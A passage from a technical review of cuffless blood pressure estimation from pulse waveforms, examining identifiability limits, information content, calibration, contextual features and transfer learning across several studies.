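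Label shift also affects rhythm detection. In this test set, 38% of the segments showed fibrillation, and with the benchmark's figures, about two in three alarms would be correct. If the same network, on the same device, monitored a group in which 2% of segments showed fibrillation, then out of 1,000 segments it would catch 16 of the 20 with fibrillation and raise 245 false alarms, so only one alarm in 16 would be correct. A watch can reduce false alarms by waiting for several irregular recordings before it alerts the wearer, but it then misses short episodes.

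## Does a pulse waveform contain enough information to determine blood pressure?

Models can lose accuracy on new patients because their training data included too few similar people. More varied data would fix this only if the pulse wave contains enough information to determine blood pressure. If two people can have the same pulse wave but different blood pressures, a model given only the wave will produce the same estimate for both, however much data it was trained on.

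The evidence suggests that a pulse waveform narrows the range of likely blood pressures, but not enough to determine a person's pressure without knowing the properties of their arteries.

### What makes a problem ill-posed

In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Otherwise, the problem is ill-posed. Estimating blood pressure from a pulse wave meets the first condition, because everyone has a blood pressure. Researchers disagree about the other two, and often confuse them with a separate difficulty that Hadamard's definition does not cover.

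If there is no unique answer, two different pressures can produce exactly the same wave, and even a perfect sensor could not separate them.

If the pressure estimate is unstable, each pressure has its own waveform, but the waveforms for 120 and 150 mmHg are so similar that a little noise can make one look like the other. A less noisy sensor or a longer recording would help distinguish them.

The best blood pressure estimate for a given pulse waveform may depend on the population it came from. An estimate that is right on average for surgical patients may be wrong on average for healthy runners with the same waveform.

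Tong, Sing Long and Schiavazzi (2024), in *InVAErt networks for amortized inference and identifiability analysis*, make a similar distinction for mathematical models of the circulation. In structural non-identifiability, a range of parameter values leads to the same output. Practical non-identifiability can come from too little data, noise or a faulty model. They add that the usual methods for inferring parameters from a measurement favour certain solutions in advance, which makes it harder to notice that several would fit. A neural network that outputs one pressure for each wave similarly hides any other pressures that would fit.

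### Equal pulse velocity, different pressures

Pulse timing is the easiest place to see the lack of a unique answer, because it has an explicit formula. Hughes and colleagues studied the arteries of dogs and found that the wall's elastic modulus $E$ grows exponentially with the pressure $P$:

$$E = E_0\,e^{\alpha P}$$

$E_0$ is the modulus at zero pressure. According to *A Fast Multimodal Ectopic Beat Detection Method Applied for Blood Pressure Estimation*, the constant $\alpha$ is 0.017 per mmHg. Putting this into the Moens–Korteweg equation and solving for pressure gives

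$$P = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{2 r \rho\, PWV^2}{h\,E_0}\right)$$

A timing sensor can at best measure the pulse wave velocity, $PWV$. The artery's radius $r$, its wall thickness $h$ and $E_0$ remain unknown, while the density of blood, $\rho$, varies little.

Suppose that two people have the same pulse wave velocity, radius and wall thickness, but person B's $E_0$ is 20% higher than person A's. Their velocities can be equal only if

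$$E_0\,e^{\alpha P_A} = 1.2\,E_0\,e^{\alpha P_B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_A - P_B = \frac{\ln 1.2}{0.017} \approx 10.7 \text{ mmHg}$$

If A's pressure is 130 mmHg, B's is about 119. B's artery wall is stiffer to begin with, so it reaches the same stiffness at a lower pressure. A wall that is 20% thicker or an artery that is 17% narrower would have the same effect as the higher $E_0$, because the effect depends only on $E_0h/r$.

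The constant $\alpha$ also varies between people. *Real-Time Cuffless Continuous Blood Pressure Estimation Using Deep Learning Model* notes that it is larger in stiffer arteries. If two people have the same $E_0$ and velocity, the one whose $\alpha$ is 10% larger has a 9% lower pressure, for example 91 instead of 100 mmHg.

Age differences can have much larger effects than these. A formula with a young adult's constants would convert the increase in aortic pulse wave velocity with age, from about 6 to 10 metres per second, into a pressure rise of $\ln\left((10/6)^2\right)/0.017$, or about 60 mmHg. Part of that rise would be real, because older people have higher pressures on average, but most of it would come from ageing of the artery wall.

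Changing the formula would not remove the problem. *Relation Between Blood Pressure and Pulse Wave Velocity for Human Arteries* (Yavarimanesh, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) comments on a proposal by Ma and colleagues that pressure equals a constant times the square of the velocity, plus a second constant. Someone still has to find both constants before the formula can give a pressure. Potail and colleagues note that the relation between PPG and blood pressure also drifts within one person. A change in muscle tone can make A's artery resemble B's within minutes.

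The formula is fairly stable, however. *Validation of New and Existing Decision Rules* derives an approximation for small changes in the transit time $T$:

$$\Delta P \approx -\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

With $\alpha = 0.017$, a 1% error in transit time, such as 2 milliseconds when the pulse takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, changes the estimate by only about 1.2 mmHg. Better timing would improve the estimate by a few mmHg, but it would not show whether the wearer's arteries resemble A's or B's.

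### The best average guess and who it is for

A model can still perform better than chance on a problem without a unique answer. For any fixed group of people, one estimate for each wave $x$ has the smallest average squared error, which is the average pressure of everyone in the group who has that wave:

$$\hat P(x) = \mathbb{E}[P \mid x]$$

This average always exists, and a large network with enough data will come close to it, but it depends on who is in the group. Suppose that everyone with a certain pulse velocity has either A's arteries and a pressure of 130 mmHg or B's stiffer arteries and a pressure of 119.3 mmHg. The best estimate then depends on what proportion of them have B's arteries.

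| Share of people at this velocity with stiffer arteries | Best single estimate (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 128.9 |
| 50% | 124.6 |
| 90% | 120.4 |

A model trained on the middle group outputs 124.6 mmHg. Its errors average zero in that group, but it is wrong by more than 5 mmHg for every person. In a clinic with many older patients, where 90% have the stiffer arteries, it would read 4.3 mmHg too high on average. This velocity was common in the training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not detect this error.

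Drugs change the mix in the same way, since a nitrate makes some patients' arteries more like A's. A new sensor can have a similar effect. If it records the pulse a few milliseconds later, people's measured velocities change, so each velocity reading corresponds to a different set of pressures.

Heart rate is much less sensitive to the mix of people. Wehenkel, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models*, explain when a wrong assumption about the population matters. They use Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a pressure given the wave is proportional to two factors:

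$$p(P \mid x) \propto p(x \mid P)\,p(P)$$

The second factor, $p(P)$, describes how common each pressure is in the population. It matters little when the first factor is sharp, meaning that only a narrow range of values could have produced the measurement. This is true of heart rate, which the gaps between pulses determine for patients and athletes alike. If many pressures could have produced the same wave, the estimate depends heavily on how common each of them is in the population.

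### Searching for matching pulses

The two-person example shows that, in theory, people with different blood pressures can have the same pulse timing. Mehta and colleagues searched recordings for matching pulses with different pressures, comparing the whole pulse wave. They cut the PPG signals in MIMIC and Aurora-BP into non-overlapping two-second windows. For each pair of windows, they shifted one signal to align with the other and calculated the Euclidean distance between them (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between samples).

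They counted a window as part of a multi-valued mapping, in which nearly identical inputs have clearly different correct answers, if another window lay within a distance of 1.0 but its systolic pressure differed by more than 8 mmHg. They ran the same search for heart rate, with a limit of 8 beats a minute, and for the arrival time of the reflected wave, with a limit of 0.02 seconds. The table gives the share of windows with at least one such match.

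| Quantity to estimate | MIMIC, same patient | MIMIC, another patient | Aurora-BP, same person | Aurora-BP, another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 33.2% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Heart rate | 0.75% | 2.10% | 0.02% | 0.89% |
| Arrival of the reflected wave | not available | not available | 0.08% | 4.78% |

Matched pulses with different pressures are more worrying when they come from the same patient. Between two people, a difference in anatomy could explain the different pressures, and a cuff reading from each person might correct for it. One patient's anatomy hardly changes during a recording, so same-patient matches probably come from noise or from changes in muscle tone and the heart's output. The exact split between same-patient and cross-patient matches in MIMIC is uncertain because the team used the UCI subset, which does not identify patients.

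When two matching windows have different pressures, they set a minimum on a model's error, but that minimum can be small. If two identical windows have pressures of 120 and 128 mmHg, a model does best by outputting 124 for both, which is wrong by only 4 mmHg each time. A model could make many errors of that size and still meet the 8 mmHg limit on the standard deviation. The percentages measure how often the pressures differ by more than 8 mmHg, but not by how much.

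The percentages also depend on how many windows the team searched, because a larger dataset offers more chances to find a match. One odd match is enough to count a window, even if 200 similar windows have the right pressure, so the 33.2% is not the share of readings that a model would get wrong. A window without a match may lack close neighbours in the data. Mehta and colleagues say that finding matches is evidence of a problem, but finding none does not prove that a reliable relation exists.

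The distance limit of 1.0 allows a typical difference of 0.063 per sample, not the 0.004 that Mehta and colleagues give. They divide 1.0 by the 250 samples in a window, but Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so two signals that differ by $d$ at every sample are $\sqrt{250}\,d$ apart. If the pulse height runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's example plots, 0.063 is about 6% of the height, and a small feature such as the notch could differ by much more.

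The team chose the limit because most pairs of consecutive windows in a recording were no further apart than that. Two pulses therefore count as "the same" if they are about as alike as one person's pulses from one moment to the next. A two-second window contains only two or three heartbeats. Averaging the pulses over half a minute would reduce the noise and allow a stricter limit, which might eliminate some of the matches. The search therefore shows that pressure is hard to determine from a short, noisy window, but it doesn't show whether the same pulse can occur at different pressures or whether small differences between pulses correspond to large differences in pressure.

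The heart rate result is a useful check that the method can recognise a quantity the wave determines, but heart rate is an easy case. If one heart beats 75 times a minute and another 83 times, their second beats are 77 milliseconds apart, so the two signals rarely count as close. A blood pressure difference of 8 mmHg has no such direct effect on the signal.

Mehta and colleagues kept the differences in pulse height within each dataset, so their matches did not come from rescaling every pulse to the same height, a common step that discards information and can create false matches. Keeping the height may even hide some matches, because a tighter strap can make two pulses look different when the pressure is the same.

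### How many bits a pulse contains

Mehta and colleagues also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the pulse and $Y$ the blood pressure, then

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the pressure, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the pulse is known. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The team divided $I(X;Y)$ by $H(Y)$ to get an information fraction.

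Mutual information is hard to estimate for a signal with hundreds of samples, so the team first reduced each signal to a small set of numbers. One method used hand-picked features: heart rate, heart rate variability, signal quality and the slope of the upstroke. The other used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a signal and then rebuild it from the compressed version. This one compressed each signal to 20 numbers.

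| Input | Dataset | Information about systolic pressure (bits) | Entropy of systolic pressure (bits) | Information fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features | MIMIC | 0.28 | 2.93 | 9.5% |
| Autoencoder | MIMIC | 0.38 | 2.93 | 12.9% |
| Hand-picked features | Aurora-BP | 0.24 | 3.68 | 6.5% |
| Autoencoder | Aurora-BP | 0.32 | 3.68 | 8.7% |
| Hand-picked features, ECG timing, age, height and weight | Aurora-BP | 0.36 | 3.68 | 9.9% |

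For heart rate, the autoencoder's information fraction was 92.2% in MIMIC and 93.1% in Aurora-BP.

Much of the information about blood pressure comes from features other than the shape of the pulse. In MIMIC, heart rate alone provided 0.12 bits, and the signal quality score provided 0.07. In Aurora-BP, the quality score (0.112 bits) was slightly more informative than heart rate (0.103). Blood pressure should not affect recording quality much, so a third factor such as movement or exercise probably influences both. A model that learned this link could not rely on it on a device with a different strap.

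Pulse arrival time was the most informative single feature in Aurora-BP, with 0.20 bits of information about blood pressure. If arrival time and pressure are jointly normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of magnitude 0.49, close to the general figure of about −0.5.

Bits can also be converted into mmHg. If pressures follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, no model that uses an input with $I$ bits of information can reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error below

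$$\sigma \cdot 2^{-I}$$

With the 0.28 bits from the hand-picked features, the factor is 0.82, so the standard deviation of the errors is at best 18% smaller than that of a constant guess. In the UCI data, where systolic pressure has a standard deviation of about 22 mmHg, this means a reduction to about 18 mmHg. The autoencoder's 0.38 bits would allow a 23% reduction, to about 17 mmHg. Reaching the 8 mmHg limit for cuff devices would take $\log_2(22/8)$, or 1.46 bits, about five times as much as the hand-picked features provide.

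The information fractions are less meaningful than the bits because they depend on how finely the pressure scale is divided. Blood pressure is continuous, so its entropy increases as the steps get smaller. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 mmHg, the entropy is about 6.5 bits in steps of 1 mmHg. The 2.93 bits in the table correspond to steps of about 12 mmHg. With steps of 1 mmHg, the same 0.28 bits would be only 4.3% of the entropy, although the pulse would be just as useful.

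The estimates in bits may be too low because features can contain only part of the information in the full wave. Mehta and colleagues trained their autoencoder until the mean squared error of the rebuilt signal was below 0.1. If they scaled the signals to a variance of 1, up to a tenth of the variation could be missing, enough to blur a faint notch.

The team's own neural network, which received the signal itself and its derivatives, had errors with a standard deviation of 15.8 mmHg, against about 22 for a constant guess. Reducing the error that much takes about 0.48 bits of information about blood pressure, more than either estimate for MIMIC. This suggests that the network used details that the features left out. But some patients may also have been in both its training and test data, and the pressures in the team's version of the data may vary less than the published figures imply.

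The estimates could also be too high. The method compares each window with its nearest neighbours, many of which probably come from the same patient a few seconds earlier, when the pressure was nearly the same. Information that only identifies the patient can therefore inflate the estimates. Mehta and colleagues also found that smaller samples of their data gave higher estimates, so a small study could easily overstate how much a pulse reveals about pressure.

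The amount of information also varied with age in Aurora-BP. Heart rate and weight were the most important features for people aged 21–29 and 60–85, but not for those in between. This is consistent with a relation between pulse and pressure that depends on the population.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that the figures may be low because PPG signals do not contain enough information, or because today's sensors are too vulnerable to noise and to changes in their surroundings. They say they do not aim to prove that estimating blood pressure from the pulse wave is impossible.

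### What a true pressure wave contains

One way to choose between these explanations is to replace the PPG signal with a much better one. In *Exploring the Limitations of Blood Pressure Estimation Using the Photoplethysmography Signal* (2024), Dias, Cardenas and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two signals from surgical patients in VitalDB: the finger PPG and the pressure wave from a catheter in an artery. The catheter wave contains the systolic and diastolic pressures directly, so they rescaled every 20-second window to run from 0 to 1, leaving only the shape, as in a PPG signal.

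For each estimate, the network received the current wave, a wave recorded from the same patient three minutes to two hours earlier, and the pressures at the time of the earlier wave. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors for systolic pressure, with and without filters that keep only certain frequencies.

| Signal | Unfiltered (mmHg) | 0.5–10 Hz (mmHg) | 0.5–3.5 Hz (mmHg) |
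|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter pressure wave, rescaled | 6.33 | 9.85 | 11.72 |
| PPG wave, rescaled | 11.82 | 11.95 | 14.04 |

The rescaled pressure wave met the limit of 8 mmHg, but the PPG wave did not. A waveform can therefore meet the limit without its absolute scale, at least with a recent calibration. For diastolic pressure, where the readings vary less, the unfiltered figures were 5.78 mmHg for the catheter and 7.27 mmHg for PPG.

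Dias and colleagues compare their networks with a rule that repeats each patient's earlier reading. This rule is easy to beat because pressure changes a great deal during surgery. Its errors had a standard deviation of 20.75 mmHg, whereas predicting the average pressure for everyone would have given 17.69 mmHg, the standard deviation of systolic pressure in the whole dataset. Compared with predicting the average, the PPG network reduced the standard deviation of the errors by 33% and the catheter network by 64%.

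The unfiltered PPG wave did about as well as a pressure wave with the frequencies above 3.5 Hz removed. This fits the description of PPG as a smoothed copy of the pressure wave. If the small arteries remove the fine detail, a better optical sensor cannot recover it. But Dias and colleagues think the hospital equipment also filters the PPG signal before storing it, and a different device could avoid that part of the loss.

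The team treats the catheter network's error of 6.33 mmHg as the best that wave shape can achieve, but this may be too optimistic. Electrical noise and rounding errors have a roughly fixed size in mmHg, so after rescaling they are larger relative to a small pulse than to a large one. A network could use them to work out the pulse's original height rather than relying on shape alone. Filtering would remove this clue. With the 0.5–10 Hz filter, the catheter network's systolic error rose by more than half, and its lead over the PPG network shrank from 5.5 to 2.1 mmHg. But the filter also removes real detail, which may explain the whole change, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

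Dias and colleagues also show two recordings from one patient in which the PPG waves look almost the same, but the pressure was 120/75 mmHg in one and 150/90 in the other. If the waves had been identical, any model using them alone would have had an average systolic error of at least 15 mmHg across the two recordings. One pair of recordings does not show how common such cases are. The study included only 1,068 of the 3,338 patients who had both signals, mainly because each patient needed at least 500 usable pairs of windows.

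### A different kind of sensor

A sensor that reaches a larger artery might avoid some of the smoothing. Crandall, Schuessler and colleagues built a smartwatch that measures electrical bioimpedance (*Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models*, 2026). It sends a weak current through the wrist and records the resistance, which falls as the radial artery fills with blood. Their neural network estimates blood pressure from this signal and is constrained to follow the equations of fluid flow.

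The watch was tested on 75 healthy people and 88 patients. Without calibration, its estimates accounted for 77% of the variation in cuff-measured systolic pressure and 81% in diastolic pressure. If the estimates and cuff readings are jointly normal, 77% corresponds to about 1.07 bits of information about systolic pressure, nearly four times what Mehta and colleagues found with hand-picked PPG features in MIMIC.

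The comparison is loose because models tend to explain more of the variation in groups with a wide range of pressures, and because the network can also receive body measurements, which help to identify the type of person. The share of variation in systolic pressure that it explained ranged from 59% in patients with other conditions to 86% in those with cardiovascular disease. Still, the result suggests that the low figures for PPG partly reflect a limit of the optical signal rather than of wrist sensors in general.

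Bioimpedance has its own unknowns. In the team's simulations, the height of the resistance pulse depended most on the artery's radius and the position of the electrodes. Moving the electrodes, as happens when someone puts the watch on differently, changed the resistance by about 10% on average. The network explained 99.8% of the variation in systolic pressure on simulated signals, performing far better than it did on real people. The team generated those signals from its own equations, so they omit anything the equations leave out.

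### Working backwards through a simulated circulation

Simulations are more useful for showing what even a perfect sensor would leave unknown. In *Pulse transit time estimation of aortic pulse wave velocity and blood pressure* (2019), Huttunen, Kärkkäinen and Lindholm simulated blood flow in thousands of virtual people with different hearts and arteries. They trained a statistical model on 5,222 of them and tested it on 943 others. The model's inputs were the exact times from the opening of the aortic valve to the arrival of the pulse's foot, steepest point, peak and notch at an artery in the neck.

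These conditions are much better than any watch could offer, but the highest correlation with systolic pressure was only 0.75, which leaves errors that spread about two thirds as widely as the pressures. More precise timing could not reduce these errors much, because the simulated signals contained no sensor noise. The errors come mainly from differences between the virtual people that the timings do not reveal, so the same timings can correspond to different pressures. The size of the errors depends on how much the team allowed arteries to vary, which the team acknowledges is partly a subjective choice.

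In the simulation, the correlation for diastolic pressure reached 0.94, and heart rate alone gave 0.85. Both would probably be weaker in real people. A slow simulated heart gives the pressure more time to fall between beats, and its rate varies independently of the arteries. In the body, reflexes link heart rate to the arteries, as when phenylephrine raises pressure and slows the heart.

Wehenkel and colleagues trained a network on simulated pulses from 4,374 virtual healthy adults aged 25 to 75, whose modelled circulation includes the 116 largest arteries. Given a pulse, the network outputs a probability distribution for each of five quantities, which shows all the plausible values instead of only the best one. The quantities are heart rate, the duration of each ejection of blood, the average diameter of the arteries, pulse wave velocity, and the resistance of the small vessels. Blood pressure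 is not among them, but mean pressure is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the small vessels.

Heart rate was easy to determine unless the noise was very strong. For about half of the virtual people, the finger pulse narrowed both ejection time and resistance to a single range. For the other half, the distribution had more than one peak, so two or more quite different combinations of ejection time and resistance could explain the same pulse. A model that outputs one number would tend to choose a value between the peaks, which may be one that hardly anyone with that pulse has.

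This is useful to know alongside the average error, because if only some pulses determine the answer, a device could in principle report a value for those and withhold it for the rest. But the finding depends on the simulator. When Wehenkel and colleagues applied their networks to 547 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, heart-rate estimates remained accurate, but ejection-time estimates had errors close to those of a guess based on age and heart rate. The ejection-time estimates were best when the team had trained the networks on very noisy signals, which suggests that the simulator gets the finer details of the wave wrong. An extended version of the work, *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers* (2024), also warns that the measurements may not determine some quantities uniquely.

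Palumbo, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling of Photoplethysmography for Non-invasive Monitoring of Cardiovascular Parameters*, avoid simulating the PPG signal. They trained one network on 333,690 pairs of real PPG and pressure recordings, so that it could generate many plausible pressure waves for a single PPG wave. A second network, trained on simulated pressure waves, then estimated the state of the circulation from each of them. The final estimate is the average over all these results, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is:

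$$p(\theta \mid y) \approx \mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid y)}\big[\,p(\theta \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the PPG wave, $x$ is a possible pressure wave, and $\theta$ is a quantity such as the heart's output. Versions that generated only one pressure wave for each PPG wave did consistently worse, which is further evidence that one PPG wave can correspond to several pressure waves.

In 128 surgical patients, the method followed rises and falls in both the volume of blood per beat and the heart's output per minute, with median within-patient correlations above 0.5, but it estimated absolute values poorly. The equal-velocity example shows why this can happen. If a person's artery stiffness is unknown but constant, it shifts all their readings by the same amount and leaves the direction of each change intact. Palumbo and colleagues similarly attribute the poor absolute values to their method's lack of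 patient-specific information.

*Real-Time Surrogate Modeling for Personalized Blood Flow Prediction and Hemodynamic Analysis* (2026) gives the clearest example of an extra measurement resolving an ambiguity. A network estimated the heart's output in virtual people from upper-arm pressure and other quantities that doctors can measure. The resistance and elasticity of the small vessels were unknown, and many combinations of them led to almost identical pressures, so the network could not determine a single answer for many of the virtual people. Adding the systolic and diastolic pressure at the wrist made the answer almost unique. More data with only the original measurements would not have resolved the ambiguity.

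## Can calibration, extra context, adaptation or uncertainty estimates repair the loss?

A cuff reading is the cheapest way to supply some of what the pulse wave leaves out. Suppose that a model's uncalibrated output is $m_0$ mmHg when a cuff measures $y_0$. The simplest calibration adds the difference to every later output $m_t$:

$$\hat y_t = m_t + (y_0 - m_0) = y_0 + (m_t - m_0)$$

In the second form, the estimate is the cuff reading plus the change in the model's output since that reading. An error caused by a person's fixed trait affects $m_t$ and $m_0$ equally, so it cancels. Mehta and colleagues explain calibration similarly. They say the wave may capture heart rate well but not vessel stiffness or blood viscosity, and a function fitted to one person accounts for those traits.

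A device with no sensor at all could simply repeat $y_0$ until the next cuff reading. A calibrated model beats that rule only if $m_t - m_0$ follows the true change in pressure closely enough. Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation of the true changes since calibration, $\sigma_M$ that of the changes in the model's output, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. If both changes average zero, the model's errors have a smaller spread than the repeated reading's only when

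$$\sigma_M < 2\rho\,\sigma_D$$

In the Oslo intensive-care study, the correlation between predicted and real pressure within patients was 0.23. At that correlation, a model whose output varies half as much as the real pressure does worse than no model. Even ideal scaling reduces the spread of the errors by only 2.7%, or by 13% if the correlation is 0.5. The reduction is $1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

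Mehta and colleagues compared the two options on MIMIC recordings, using catheter pressures in place of cuff readings:

| Method | Standard deviation of systolic error (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the average pressure of the first three windows | 8.61 |
| Network, corrected by its error in the first window | 9.82 |
| Network without calibration | 10.9 |

Repeating the calibration value, without using the pulse, gave the smallest spread of errors and nearly met the 8 mmHg limit for cuff devices. The recordings last about six minutes on average, so the pressure has little time to change. The comparison also slightly favours the repeated value, which averages three windows, whereas the network's correction depends on one. The uncalibrated network's 10.9 mmHg is well below the 15.8 mmHg that the same design scored on the full range of pressures, probably because the team used more heavily filtered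 signals here.

The team also found that the calibrated network's error stayed low for the first few days after calibration and then climbed steeply. Mehta and colleagues therefore argue that a device that needs a cuff reading every six months should be tested on people followed for at least six months. By contrast, a watch-based method by Cao and colleagues needs calibration before every estimate.

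In some benchmarks, "calibration" means much more than a cuff reading. Moulaeifard and colleagues report systolic and diastolic errors of 9.0 and 5.8 mmHg on PulseDB with calibration, compared with 13.9 and 8.5 without it. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, which uses the surgical half of the same data, explains that the calibrated version puts the same patients in the training and test sets. That version has 418,986 training segments from 1,293 patients, or about 54 minutes of catheter-labelled signal per person, which a watch owner could not provide.

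### Why a calibration expires

The velocity formula from the previous section shows which changes matter. If a device measures pulse wave velocity at calibration ($PWV_0$) and again later ($PWV_t$), subtracting one pressure from the other gives

$$P_t - P_0 = \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{PWV_t}{PWV_0}$$

The formula leaves out the artery's radius $r$, wall thickness $h$ and baseline stiffness $E_0$ on the assumption that they stay constant. If $E_0h/r$ changes by a factor $k$ after calibration, the estimate is wrong by $(\ln k)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.017$ per mmHg, a 10% increase makes the device read 5.6 mmHg too high.

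Ageing changes $E_0h/r$ slowly. The 60 mmHg calculated earlier, spread over 50 years, is equivalent to at most a little over 1 mmHg a year. A drug that relaxes the artery wall can act within minutes. If it lowers $E_0h/r$ by a fifth, the device reads 13 mmHg too low, on top of any true fall in pressure. Shape-based devices can instead read too high. The wristband Tan and colleagues tested stayed near its calibration value and missed nearly all of a 20 mmHg fall.

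Changing the strap tension barely affects the arteries of the arm but alters the recorded arrival time. In finger experiments by Chandrasekhar and colleagues, this was enough to shift the blood pressure estimate by about 11 mmHg. The error can appear when the wearer tightens the strap and disappear when they loosen it.

A monthly cuff reading can correct for ageing but not for a strap that shifts every night. After a change of medication, a new cuff reading can restore the calibration, but that reading already shows whether the drug worked. Potail and colleagues know of no public dataset that follows people for weeks or months with repeated reference readings, several types of device and recorded skin tone, so developers have little shared data for measuring how quickly calibrations become inaccurate.

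Using more cuff readings for the initial calibration reduces error. In *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, Adewumi and Oladunni calibrated models to the same 653 Aurora-BP participants with one, two or three readings. The systolic MAE fell from 8.26 to 7.75 and then 7.52 mmHg. The error from using the average cuff value as every prediction fell by about the same amount, from 10.55 to 9.79 mmHg, so the benefit came from a less noisy starting point. In an earlier analysis of 168 participants, they replaced the initial calibration with the most recent cuff reading, which could be only minutes old. This change produced 84% of the total improvement from 7.97 to 5.90 mmHg, so frequent recalibration can make almost any model look accurate.

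### Adding posture, activity and time

A wearable could also use information from outside the pulse wave, such as activity and posture. Blood pressure rises during exercise and changes with posture, so this context might help a model estimate it correctly from an ambiguous pulse. Adewumi and Oladunni tested how much the pulse wave adds once a model has contextual information.

Each of the 653 participants began with three cuff readings. The models then estimated 7,879 later readings from people left out of training, some taken within an hour and others 21 to 33 hours later. Their pulse-wave inputs were eleven measures of the wave's spread, shape and regularity, plus a signal-quality rating. Using the average of the initial cuff readings as the estimate for every later reading gave errors of 9.79 mmHg for systolic and 6.77 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The table gives the trained models' errors,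 systolic first.

| Input to the model | MAE with time since calibration (mmHg) | MAE without it (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuff readings | 8.43 / 6.47 | 10.02 / 6.81 |
| Cuff readings, pulse wave | 8.11 / 6.26 | 8.97 / 6.48 |
| Cuff readings, posture, activity | 7.92 / 6.26 | 8.08 / 6.27 |
| Cuff readings, posture, activity, pulse wave | 7.71 / 6.13 | 7.77 / 6.18 |

Adding the pulse wave to a model that already had the time, posture and activity lowered the error by 0.214 mmHg for systolic and 0.135 mmHg for diastolic pressure. Both gains are statistically significant but too small to matter to a doctor. The systolic gain is about a tenth of the full model's advantage over repeating the cuff value. When the model was not given the time, the systolic gain from the pulse wave rose to 0.305 mmHg, and the diastolic gain was no longer clearly above zero.

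The pulse wave helped more when the model had no information about time, posture or activity, lowering the systolic error by 1.05 mmHg. Most of that gain overlapped with the information in the activity label, so the model may have used the wave largely to detect that someone had been exercising, which an accelerometer could also do.

Adding the time since calibration to the model that used only cuff readings cut its systolic error by 1.6 mmHg. This helped because everyone followed the same protocol, so the time roughly indicated which stage a participant had reached. Daily life has no such schedule, and a watch would not receive the protocol's activity labels either.

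These results may understate what the pulse can contribute, because eleven summary measures describe a waveform only crudely. In a later series on the same people, the pair used richer pulse and accelerometer features and left out the protocol's labels. The errors fell to 7.36 mmHg for systolic pressure and 5.47 for diastolic. Adding earlier sensor recordings reduced them by only 0.06 and 0.03 mmHg. This series has no matching model without the pulse, so the lower errors cannot be attributed to the pulse. The pair had also reused the same dataset many times, which tends to make later results look better than they should.

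Individual errors were still large. The main model had almost no bias, but its systolic errors had a standard deviation of 11.0 mmHg, and 13% of them exceeded 15 mmHg. A separate model for surgical patients, calibrated with three windows early in the operation, had a systolic error of 15.8 mmHg using context alone and 15.4 mmHg with the pulse wave added.

The original Aurora project, by Mieloszyk and colleagues, had already compared groups of sensor features with simple baselines in 1,125 people. MedTech Intelligence's *Tonometry Superior for Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring* reports that tonometry features did better than the baselines and every other group of features. A tonometer presses on an artery and records the force of each pulse, so its signal is closer to the pressure wave than an optical signal is. The tonometry finding fits the result that a rescaled catheter wave beat the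 optical wave in surgical patients. The project's overall results were clearly negative for wearable devices that analyse the pulse wave, with or without arrival time.

Microsoft, whose researchers ran the project, reported that predictions were much better for young people and people with normal blood pressure. Developers had mostly tested cuffless devices on small groups of such people. The narrower range of pressures in these groups probably explains part of the difference.

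Adewumi and Oladunni also tried skin type as extra context. In the 168-person analysis, adding it to the model changed the systolic error by 0.003 mmHg, and a fuller version that also reweighted the groups increased the error by 0.3 mmHg. Rescaling the optical signal according to skin type did not help overall, and it increased the systolic error by 0.2 mmHg for the 25 people with the two darkest skin types. Twenty-five people are too few to determine whether a better correction exists.

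Heart-rate estimates improved more with an extra signal. In a separate dataset of 108 people, combining visible and infrared signals, weighted by quality, gave an error of 3.7 beats a minute, against 4.4 for visible light alone and 5.0 for infrared alone. Both signals record the same heartbeats, so the estimate can rely on one when the other is noisy.

### Adapting the model to new people

Transfer learning changes the model itself, whereas the earlier remedies changed the weights given to training examples or repaired signals affected by poor wrist contact. Developers train a network on a large source dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset from the new setting or person. They assume that the early layers have learned general features of pulses and that only the link to blood pressure needs adjusting.

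Kim and Baek (2026), in *Evaluating cross-dataset transfer learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, pretrained networks on other datasets and fine-tuned them to individual surgical patients in VitalDB. Their errors were 3.53 mmHg for systolic and 1.96 mmHg for diastolic pressure, but each patient supplied a great deal of reference data. The comparison that Adewumi and Oladunni compiled shows how this differs from other calibrated studies of surgical patients:

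| Study | Reference data from each patient | Systolic MAE (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Adewumi and Oladunni | Three windows early in the operation | 15.4 |
| Dias and colleagues | One window, 3 minutes to 2 hours earlier | 9.2 |
| Joung and colleagues | A calibration recording paired with each new one | 8.0 |
| Kim and Baek | 1,800 five-second segments (2.5 hours) | 3.5 |

The studies used different patients and models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the reference data. Dias and colleagues also left out pairs in which systolic pressure had changed by more than 60 mmHg. Still, the lowest error comes from the study with by far the most personal data. Kim and Baek tried between 50 and 1,800 segments, which is four minutes to 2.5 hours of continuous catheter readings, and a patient with a catheter in place does not need a watch to measure blood pressure.

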